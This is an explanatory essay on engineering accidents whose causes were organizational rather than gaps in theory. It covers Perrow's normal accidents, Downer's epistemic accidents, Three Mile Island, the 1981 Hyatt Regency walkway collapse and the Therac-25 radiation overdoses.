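# Engineering accidents whose lessons were organizational rather than theoretical

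## Two things an accident can teach

After a serious engineering accident, a government board, a special commission or the manufacturer investigates what broke and why, and often several of them do so at once. They also have to determine whether the failure involved something nobody in the field knew or something people knew but did not use, because the two require different remedies. Engineers who misjudged how a metal cracks need research and new design rules. But if they understood the cracking and nobody read the inspection report, the organization needs to be fixed, and more research on metal would not help.

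A *mechanism gap* is an accident whose physical or computational cause nobody in the relevant field understood beforehand. In 1988, for example, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its cabin roof because tiny cracks beside its rivets had suddenly joined up, which engineers had not thought possible.

A *process failure* is an accident whose mechanism people already understood, and which was caused by faults in checking, communication, incentives or decision-making. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), mentions the cargo doors of the DC-10 airliner, which blew open three times despite repeated warnings, the third time killing everyone on a full aircraft.

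*Unabsorbed knowledge* lies between the two. In these cases, somebody had observed or explained the phenomenon, but the system's designers had not made that knowledge part of their practice. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways under its first crowds in 2000, although engineers had already described the same sway on other footbridges.

An accident's class can depend on when it happens. The first failure of a given kind may be a mechanism gap, but once investigators have published the explanation, an identical failure ten years later belongs to a different class.

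### Three theories

Until the late 1970s, almost all the people who explained disasters were engineers, as Downer recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Then sociologists began to read the inquiry reports.

The British sociologist Barry Turner pioneered this work with *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), which looked for common features in the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found rigid beliefs inside institutions, dismissed complaints from outsiders, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from larger ones, information lost between departments, disregard of regulations, and a habit of playing down danger as it grew. These conditions had built up over years, which Turner called an incubation period, until a triggering event, often a small one, exposed them all together. He called such a disaster a *failure of foresight*, meaning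 that the warnings existed and the organization did not act on them.

The retrospective *Barry Turner* collects passages in which Turner argues that one person's error rarely becomes a catastrophe without time and the resources of a large organization. A mistaken assumption near the top of a hierarchy passes down like any other instruction, and competent people carry it out. For the same reason, he thought a run of random events was very unlikely to produce a large disaster by itself. He also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. Later sociologists built on his account. The best-known extension is Diane Vaughan's *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of anomalies because earlier ones did no harm.

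Perrow disagreed about the random events. In a large plant something trivial is always out of order, such as a stuck valve, a failed bulb, or a label hanging over a gauge. Designers expect this and provide backups. But a plant with enough parts has so many possible combinations of trivial faults that a disastrous one will occur eventually, even if the odds against each particular combination are a billion to one. Perrow called the result a *normal accident*, meaning that it is inevitable in certain systems, though not common.

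Two properties make a system prone to what Perrow called normal accidents. One is complexity, by which he meant that parts interact in ways their operators neither expect nor readily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance spreads quickly and automatically, leaving little time to intervene. An assembly line is tightly coupled but not complex, because a stoppage halts everything but everyone can see where it began. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the sociology department can collapse without disrupting the physics department. Perrow rated nuclear power plants high on both properties.

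His example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control-room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They saw water filling the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the circuit, and cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the tank from filling completely. The core overheated and partly melted, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

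Perrow adds the kind of detail his theory depends on. The relief valve's indicator showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. Somebody had left two other valves shut after a routine test. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some of them off. Each fault was ordinary, but together they created a situation that even the manufacturer's experts found mysterious at the time.

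Three Mile Island is a problematic example because there had been fairly good warnings. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had written a report describing how such an accident would unfold, which reached the NRC in November 1977, sixteen months before the event. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the core escaped damage because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and they found the fault quickly. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo was passed between departments for months, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island.

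These particulars come from Perrow's own article, but he argues that they became warnings only in retrospect. The NRC received about 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. The operators would have had to remember the right memo and also recognize, from misleading instruments, that they were in the accident it described. Perrow has strong evidence for his view, because the new instructions that Babcock and Wilcox issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the company moved them back towards the old ones. If experts could not state the lesson correctly even after the accident, it is a little hard to blame a busy office for missing it beforehand.

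Andrew Hopkins, an Australian critic of the theory, concluded in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that management failures readily explain the accident, above all failures to pass on information. He added that Perrow had wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management explanation does this equally well. Similarly, the GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of the various inquiries by the US Congress's auditors, reports that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

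Hopkins seems to be right in this argument. Perrow shows convincingly why the knowledge was hard to use, but not that it was missing. By his own account, the path from a stuck valve to an uncovered core was documented well before March 1979. By the classification above, Three Mile Island belongs with the process failures, or at most with unabsorbed knowledge. This doesn't refute the general theory, but it removes its main example. Hopkins had objected earlier, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its concepts badly. Perrow would have granted the point about numbers. In a later passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organizational and ultimately sociocultural factors.

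John Downer, a sociologist of technology, thought that both theories had overlooked accidents that happen because an engineering belief was false, even though there were reasonable and logical grounds for holding it before the event. He calls these *epistemic accidents*. Downer rejects Perrow's assumption that sufficiently careful engineers would have prevented component failure accidents, in which one part fails and brings down the whole system in a predictable way.

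A test is useful because it simplifies the world, so whoever designs it must decide what to leave out. But the number of factors that might matter has no limit, and testers can control only some of them. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the example of a soil bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added the resulting sludge to living soil, the wheat in it died within two weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial safety tests could not have revealed the danger because they used sterile soil. (Scientists have argued bitterly over how close anyone came to releasing the bacterium.) A mistaken assumption of this kind shapes both the product and the test that is supposed to catch the product's faults.

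Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, whatever one makes of any particular case. Some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the most rigorous beliefs are somewhat uncertain, so Downer concludes that some accidents will result from rigorous beliefs that are false. This does not strictly follow, because both premises could be true even if every accident happened to come from a sloppy belief and the rigorous ones always held up. That would be odd, and the conclusion is very plausible, but it is plausible because of the record of actual accidents, so the theory depends on its cases more than Downer allows.

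### Normal and epistemic accidents compared

Perrow and Downer agree that some accidents are unavoidable but differ on why. Downer identifies five implications of this difference.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers predict it? | No. There are too many possible combinations of trivial faults. | No. The design and its tests can rest on the same false belief. |
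| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again? | Very unlikely in the same form | Likely, until somebody corrects the belief |
| Does it challenge design theory? | Rarely. Everyone knew that valves stick. | Yes. Engineers have to revise what they believed. |
| Do engineers learn much from it? | Little, and always the same lesson | A great deal |

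Most of this depends on how likely the accident is to recur. A plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating the exact coincidence of valves and warning lights that Downer, following Perrow, finds at Three Mile Island, so preventing that coincidence achieves very little. But a false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it. If one fails, the next of similar age and use probably will too, so an investigator who finds the error protects the whole fleet.

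Downer uses this to explain why airliner makers are so conservative. They were slow to replace aluminium with composites, despite the obvious advantages, because switching meant giving up decades of hard-won experience of how aluminium behaves. He extends the argument in his book *Rational Accidents*, where he doubts that the builders of other hazardous technologies can match aviation's record.

The table omits the most common kind of accident. Downer says that epistemic accidents are a small part of a much larger pool, and that many of the rest, perhaps most, result from organizational errors. For these process failures, the answers to the same five questions differ from those in the table. People could have predicted the accident, and often somebody did. It is more likely where bad news travels slowly or can harm whoever reports it. It can happen again, possibly with entirely different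 hardware, because replacing the broken part doesn't change how people make decisions. It doesn't change design theory. Engineers can learn a lot from it, but hardly any of it is about materials or machines, so an engineer who reads the report only for the physics may think it contains nothing new.

### Causes within causes

The causes of an accident are nested, as Downer puts it, with each explanation raising a further question. The core at Three Mile Island overheated because it was short of water, which happened because a valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the emergency supply. They cut it back because their instrument readings were misleading and they were afraid of filling the pressurizer. Nobody had told them that this was the wrong thing to fear, because the memo that would have told them was still circulating in the manufacturer's offices. The accident had both physical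 and organizational causes, and identifying one kind doesn't make the other redundant.

Any accident with a physical cause can therefore have an organizational one as well, and there is little point in asking which is the real cause. The classification depends on whether investigators learned something new about the physics or only about the organization. If the physics surprised the relevant experts, the accident was a mechanism gap, even if the company was also badly run. An accident of any severity was a process failure if the physics was already in the textbooks and investigators discovered only an organizational fault, such as a department that had stopped checking drawings.

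Investigators use specific terms for these levels. The *proximate cause* is the event or condition that directly produced the accident, such as the loss of cooling water. A *contributing factor* made the accident more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone. The *probable cause* is an investigating body's formal finding of what produced the accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board issues these findings for transport accidents. The cause is called "probable" because the evidence may be incomplete. How far back along the chain of causes the finding reaches depends on the investigator's *stop rule*, the criterion for ending the search.

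Two official analyses of Three Mile Island largely agreed on what had happened in the control room but differed on the cause. Perrow reports that the President's Commission on the accident named inappropriate actions by the operators as the major cause, and treated design, training and procedures as contributing factors. Consultants working for the NRC examined what had produced the same errors and concluded that the operators were not deficient. They attributed the errors to inadequate equipment design, poor presentation of information, and faulty procedures and training.

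People also have a stake in where the search ends. According to Perrow, the owners of a dangerous plant most want to call an accident unique, an act of God for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they prefer to call it discrete, meaning that one thing went wrong and they have now fixed it. Babcock and Wilcox took this second line after Three Mile Island, saying that one valve had failed and the operators had not followed correct procedure.

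Downer saw that his own category could be used in a similar way, since a company in trouble would be glad to hear that nobody could have known. He answers that some accidents really are less blameworthy than they look, but that it will be very difficult to say which, because in hindsight every epistemic accident looks like one that someone should have foreseen. The 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima is an example. Downer argues that the plant's flood defences matched the best seismology available when engineers designed them. But he concedes that they may not have matched the best seismology of 2011, and that this weakens the claim to innocence if operators have a duty to keep up with the science.

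## The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981

On the evening of July 17, 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, during a dance contest. At about 7:05, two of the lobby's three overhead walkways fell onto the crowd. The hotel had been open for roughly a year.

The city's mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal measurement laboratory, to find the most probable cause of the collapse. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), gives 113 deaths, 111 in the first count and two among the injured who died later. Judge Smith's 1988 appeal ruling on the engineers' licences, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, and the engineer Randall Bernhardt's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (2016) both give 114. None of the three explains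 the difference. The simplest explanation is that one more of the injured died after the laboratory made its count.

### The load path

The walkways joined the hotel's tower to a block that held the ballroom and restaurants. The fourth-floor walkway ran directly above the second-floor one. The third-floor walkway hung separately, off to one side, and did not fall.

Each walkway was about 120 feet long and had four spans. Its ends rested on the buildings, and three steel crossbeams, called *box beams*, held up the floor where the spans met. The steel fabricator had made each beam from two C-shaped channels, set with their open sides facing each other and welded along the edges where they met. Near each end of the beam, a steel *hanger rod*, an inch and a quarter thick, came down through a vertical hole in this welded seam. A nut and washer on the rod held the beam up from below, so the nut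 pressed on the thin lips of the two channels and the weld between them.

A free-body argument gives the load each nut had to carry. It isolates one part of a structure and adds up the forces on it, which must cancel if the part is to stay still. Here the part is one end of a fourth-floor box beam, and each walkway is assumed to put a load P on each of its connections.

In the original drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The fourth-floor walkway pushed its beam end down with a force P, so the nut underneath had to push up with P. The rod carried the second-floor walkway's load directly to the roof, so that load did not bear on the fourth-floor beam.

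The fabricator replaced the long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from the same beam, four inches further in, and ran down to the second floor. The beam end now carried P from its own floor and another P from the lower rod, so the nut on the upper rod had to support 2P.

The change was like going from two people each gripping a rope to one person gripping the rope while the other holds on to his legs. The rope carries the same weight in both cases, but the upper person's grip has to be twice as strong. Similarly, the rod at the roof carried 2P in both arrangements, so anyone who considered only the rods would have seen no change.

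### What the investigators measured

The walkways were already evidence in lawsuits, and at first a court order allowed the National Bureau of Standards only to look at, photograph and measure the debris. Later orders let its engineers weigh spans and cut out pieces. They never obtained the original design calculations.

To find out how strong the connections had been, they made copies of the box beams, 60 short lengths and seven full-length beams, and pulled on the rods with hydraulic cylinders until the connections failed. They varied the welding process, the depth and length of the weld, the washers and the nuts. The welding process made little difference. The area of weld between the rod hole and the end of the beam accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in strength. They checked these results against tests on a real box beam from the third-floor walkway.

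The investigators also had to reconstruct the load. They weighed the spans, which came to about 17,750 pounds each, about 8 percent more than the drawings implied. Witnesses spoke of up to 100 people on the second-floor walkway and 40 or 50 on the fourth, but a tape shot by a local television crew a few minutes before the collapse showed only about 40 on the second. The investigators settled on 63 people as a credible upper limit for both walkways together, or about 10,000 pounds at average weights. The building code required the two walkways to carry about 194,000 pounds of people. The investigators also checked the tempo of the band's music and concluded that dancing would have added very little to the load.

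The table gives the results in kips. A kip is a thousand pounds of force.

| | Two rods, as built | One continuous rod, as first drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on a fourth-floor connection | 40.7 | 20.3 |
| Ultimate capacity expected under the code | 68 | 33.9 |
| Average capacity estimated from the tests | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Load on the most heavily loaded connection that evening | 21.4 | 11.5 |

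The second row is the first multiplied by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that applied. The heaviest load at the moment of collapse was 21.4 kips, or 31 percent of the 68 kips that a connection designed to the code should have been able to hold. The connections could hold only about 18.6 kips, or 27 percent. Smith mistakenly gives 31 percent, the figure for the load, as the capacity of the finished connection.

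The right-hand column shows that the design was unlawful even before the rods were changed, although the usual account is that the change ruined a sound design. The original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength expected under the code. It would still have held that evening's crowd with a good deal to spare, so the change explains why the walkways fell when they did. The third-floor walkway kept its single rods, and its connections had only about 53 percent of the strength they should have had.

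Given these figures, it is a little surprising that the walkways stood for a year. At two of the six fourth-floor connections, the estimated strength was less than the weight of the empty walkways. The National Bureau of Standards noted that the real channels were slightly thicker than those in its copies, and that comparable tests on the real beam tended towards the top of the predicted range, so the estimates may be somewhat low. An error of a kip or two hardly affects the conclusion, because the shortfall was almost 50 kips. Bent steel in the debris suggested that the collapse began at the east end of the middle fourth-floor beam. The other connections had no spare strength to take up the load from that one, and they failed too.

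### How the change got through

G.C.E. International, a structural engineering firm, was responsible for the hotel's structure. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer. Havens Steel Company fabricated the steel.

Bernhardt, relying on a chronology by another engineer, Gregory Luth, describes a rushed project in which construction often ran ahead of the design. The first project engineer and a senior designer left G.C.E. early in the project, taking with them much of what they knew about the walkways. Havens had an outside firm finish incomplete *shop drawings*, the detailed drawings a fabricator uses to cut and assemble the steel.

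Each company also thought the other had engineered the connection, so neither did. Structural engineers in Kansas City customarily left many connections to the fabricator and indicated this in how they drew them. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the box-beam connections. But his final drawings left out the loads shown on his preliminary sketches, and the connections looked finished, so Havens treated them as finished. The state commission that later heard the case agreed with Havens about what the drawings conveyed.

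Havens then ran into fabrication problems with the long rods and asked Duncan to approve two shorter ones. People have disputed his answer ever since. In Luth's chronology, the engineers approved the change conditionally and asked for a formal request, which Havens never sent. One of the architects testified that he had asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was structurally sound and that Duncan had assured him it was. The engineers maintained that the conversation had been about appearance. Smith was not persuaded, since an architect would have little reason to consult a structural engineer about that.

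The missing request matters less because G.C.E. received the change on paper, in Havens's shop drawings, which were dated January and February 1979 and clearly showed the two rods. A G.C.E. technician who checked the drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." He was right about the rods, but the question should have led him to the connection, where the load had doubled. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, and he did not make one. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings as reviewed.

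The last good opportunity came in October 1979, when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. Poor workmanship caused the collapse, but while investigating it the engineers found errors in their own drawings for other parts of the atrium. The owner and architect then paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. reported that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory," but its engineers had checked only the roof steel.

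Workers on the site may have understood the danger better. On October 30, 1979, the architect's staff wrote in their daily log that fitters were reportedly refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium connections. The log does not include the comment, which may have had nothing to do with the box beams. Even without this log entry, the sequence is close to what Barry Turner meant by a failure of foresight. A technician's question, a partial collapse and a paid request for a review were each a reason to check the walkways, but nobody did the calculation.

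### Who answers for a connection

In February 1984 Missouri's licensing board for engineers filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued 442 pages of findings. The board revoked all three certificates, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. A grand jury found no evidence of illegal action by the designers. According to Bernhardt, victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages.

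The engineers' main defence was that they had followed local custom in expecting the fabricator to design the connections, and should not have to answer for its mistakes. Gillum testified that he had no authority over the people who made the shop drawings and so could not accept responsibility for their work.

Smith rejected this because of the statute's wording. In Missouri, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attaches a statement disclaiming the rest. Gillum had attached none, and custom could not override the statute. The duty was *non-delegable*: an engineer may let somebody else design a connection but still has to answer for it. The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if nothing had fallen, because they had already failed in their duty by the time the defective walkways were installed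 with their approval.

The court accepted the commission's definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty." It reversed one finding, that Gillum had committed misconduct over the review of the atrium, because the board had not charged him with it. The evidence for that finding was sound, and the court still used it to judge his general attitude to his responsibilities.

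The ruling makes clear whom to hold responsible but explains less about why the mistake happened. The board had power only over licence holders, and the statute exempted the fabricator's employees. The rushed schedule and the loss of experienced staff were not offences the board could punish. A licensing statute acts as a stop rule, ending the search for causes at the person whose seal is on the drawings. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the public from particular engineers, but other firms could have the same weaknesses.

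In a 1984 report on structural failures, prompted partly by the Hyatt collapse, a congressional committee suggested that building codes require inspections of critical structural components. The International Building Code now requires them. Bernhardt adds that engineering firms should ensure that a qualified engineer designs every connection at some point, that a second person checks the calculations and details, and that even small changes go through a formal process. He also reports that the hotel's structural engineer had asked three times to have someone on site during construction, and thinks this might have averted the collapse. That may be generous to the engineer's firm, since the owner did pay it to check the atrium and it left out the walkways.

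### Whether the collapse revealed anything new

The collapse also taught engineers something about structures. The doubling of the load can be worked out in two lines of arithmetic, but the National Bureau of Standards needed dozens of tests to establish how strong the connection was. Its engineers explained that the connection was not among those suggested in the American steel industry's design manual. The industry's specification was written for concentrated loads in line with a beam's upright walls, not for a rod that pulled on the lips between them. Without tests or a proven method of calculation, nobody could be reasonably certain how much the connection would carry.

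Engineers did not know the strength of this one unusual detail, but they did know how such a detail fails. A concentrated load can buckle or fold thin steel, and the specification called for stiffeners or bearing plates to spread the force. The drawings showed neither. If the manual does not cover a connection, an engineer is supposed to calculate its strength, test it or choose another one.

The investigators also had a harder question than the designers. To decide whether 63 people could have brought these walkways down, they needed to know the connection's strength to within a kip or two. Duncan only had to know whether it would reach 68 kips. It fell almost 50 kips short, and even a rough check would probably have exposed a shortfall that large.

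Both companies had people who could have made the check. Havens employed engineers who could design such connections. Duncan had never designed walkways like these, but he told the commission that he had calculated whether the beam's walls could take the load before he approved the two rods. If so, he knew that the change needed a calculation. The commission found no record of one in G.C.E.'s files. The collapse was a process failure rather than a case of unabsorbed knowledge, and the tests produced a figure that the designers should have calculated before anyone built the walkways.

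## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died of complications, one of whom already had terminal cancer. The machine's makers had calculated the risks of their design but apparently left its software out of the calculation.

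Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that also designed nuclear reactors, built the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them. The standard account of the accidents is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson and her doctoral student Clark Turner, who was also a lawyer. They relied on lawsuits, letters and regulators' internal memos because no official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book on software safety. They could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed the software, and inferred most of what they wrote about its management.

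### Two beams from one machine

A medical accelerator produces a narrow beam of fast electrons. The electrons can treat a tumour near the surface of the body. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could do both, and a turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam.

In electron mode, magnets on the turntable spread the beam over the treatment area to reduce it to a safe intensity. In X-ray mode, the turntable put the target in the beam, along with a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the machine needed an electron current about 100 times greater than in electron mode. A third position, the *field light*, held only a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would fall, and nobody expected the beam to be on in that position.

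The high current was therefore safe only when the X-ray equipment was in the beam's path. Without that equipment, a concentrated beam reached the patient at many times the intended strength. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. Some Therac-25 patients received more than 15,000 rads, though over a small area.

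Makers of such machines had traditionally guarded against this with *interlocks*, electrical or mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the right equipment is in place. AECL's earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and used software for many of the interlocks' functions. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and reusing some routines from the Therac-20.

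### The fault at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared a man for electron treatment of his upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed the return key several times to reach the bottom of the screen. The display showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready.

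The program ran several tasks concurrently by switching rapidly among them, and the tasks exchanged information through shared variables. A keyboard task stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-byte variable. A second task used one byte to position the turntable, and a data-entry routine used the other to look up the beam settings. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task set a *completion flag*, a variable indicating that data entry was finished.

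The fault then developed as follows:

1. The operator entered "x" and reached the command line. The keyboard task stored the code for X-rays and set the completion flag.
2. The data-entry routine read its byte, loaded the X-ray settings and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The routine was supposed to watch for edits during this delay. But it looked for them only while another flag was set, and the program cleared that flag too early, after the first of several short waits. From then on it missed any change.
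4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line within the eight seconds. The keyboard task updated the shared variable.
5. The turntable task read its byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The magnets were now ready, and the data-entry routine found the completion flag set. It passed control to the next phase without reading its own byte again, so the beam kept its X-ray settings.

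The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and apparently nothing in the program compared the two. The completion flag was also flawed because it recorded only that the cursor had been on the command line, not whether it was still there. Programmers call this kind of error a *race condition* because the result depends on which of two concurrent events happens first.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. The machine also classed the fault as minor and let the operator clear it by pressing "P" to proceed. Such stops were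 routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days.

The operator pressed "P" to proceed. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, she acted sensibly on an instrument reading that was badly wrong. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she learned of his distress only when he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

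The second known fault was simpler. Before a treatment, the program ran a setup test several hundred times while it waited for other events, and each run added one to a counter. A separate task checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. On January 17, 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, an operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. The turntable was still in the field-light position, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the fault by having the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

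### Blown fuses in Chicago

The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, heard about the accidents and tried to reproduce the error on the centre's Therac-20, at first without success. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After two months, Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and that the same bug was the cause.

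The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, where it blew fuses, because independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and would not let the beam turn on. The Therac-25 had the same fault without the hardware protection, and it killed people. This comparison is probably about as close to a controlled experiment as accident research gets. Because the protection worked so well, though, for years nobody had a pressing reason to ask why the fuses were blowing. AECL's quality assurance manager did not even know that the Therac-25 used routines from the Therac-20.

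### What the hospitals heard

The doses below are estimates. Clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results on different machines.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | AECL said that the fault the hospital suspected was impossible. |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | AECL suspected a switch on the turntable. |
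| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure, but much lower than in 1987 | AECL ruled out the machine, and the hospital recorded "cause unknown". |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | AECL suggested an electrical problem. |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL repeated the fault | The hospital's physicist found the data-entry fault. |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | AECL found the counter fault. |

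After the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta clinic, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued in the autumn. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that nobody had reported the injury to the company before March 1986.

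At Hamilton, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It attributed the malfunction to a temporary failure of one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, and redesigned that part of the machine. The company then told its customers that the changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, but told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident. These claims were inconsistent, because nobody can calculate how much a repair has reduced a risk without knowing what the risk was.

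When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip, the staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the pattern. They also wrote to AECL. The company replied in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, gave two pages of technical reasons, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because of the claimed improvement in its safety.

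By then AECL knew about Hamilton and had received the Marietta lawsuit. A month later, after the first Tyler accident, its engineers ran tests for a day, failed to reproduce Malfunction 54 and said the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says that he asked the engineers about other overexposures and that they told him AECL knew of none. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the machine burned a second man, who died within three weeks.

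This time Hager took the machine out of service and investigated the accident himself. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and they repeated it until Malfunction 54 reappeared. They found that the fault occurred only when the edits were made quickly, and Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the fault, and Hager told him that he needed to type faster.

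AECL's first remedy was a letter telling users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger.

The people who gave these assurances may have believed them. FDA investigators remarked that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, so the person answering one hospital may not have known about reports from another. Regulators knew little more, partly because American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Information got lost between departments, as Barry Turner had described, and also between organizations.

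Canadian regulators saw part of the danger, and in November 1985 they asked AECL to make the machine stop completely after a dose-rate malfunction, so that an operator could not continue by pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the permitted number of retries from five to three. If it had complied, the first Tyler patient would probably have been spared the second exposure, though the first alone may have been enough to kill him.

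### One bug after another

Leveson and Turner conclude that finding and fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe, because "there will always be another bug." The history of the Therac-25 supports this conclusion well. AECL repaired a switch after the Hamilton accident, and then Hager found the data-entry fault. While AECL and the FDA were still negotiating over that repair, the counter fault injured a patient. By February 1987 the FDA knew of further problems, including editing keys that could start the beam if an operator pressed them at the wrong moment.

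More testing might not have helped much, since both known faults occurred only if an operator acted within a narrow interval. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant hours of use. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson calls this confusing reliability with safety. The program had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, which made it reliable and encouraged AECL to think it was safe. The company's 1983 risk analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

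In February 1987 the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The remedy had to work even if the software failed, so AECL's final plan, completed that July, added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the program was doing. It also added a device that independently measured the turntable's position. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a device in September 1985.

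Leveson and Turner object to accounts that stop at the bugs, though they do not claim that the bugs were unimportant. Such accounts leave out the missing interlocks, the unrealistic risk figures and the absence of any procedure for investigating complaints. Leveson later developed this approach into a general model of accidents. They add that coding errors were an unusual cause of computer-related accidents, most of which happen because the software does what its specification requires and the specification is wrong or incomplete. The Therac-25 fits this pattern better than it first appears, since nobody seems to have required the program to check that the turntable and the beam settings agreed.

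Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, returned to the case after thirty years and found that little had changed. Similar radiation overdoses had continued, companies were still replacing hardware protection with software, and investigators still blamed operators for problems caused by bad design. She also considered the FDA's regulation of medical software weak, although she had praised its original response to the accidents.

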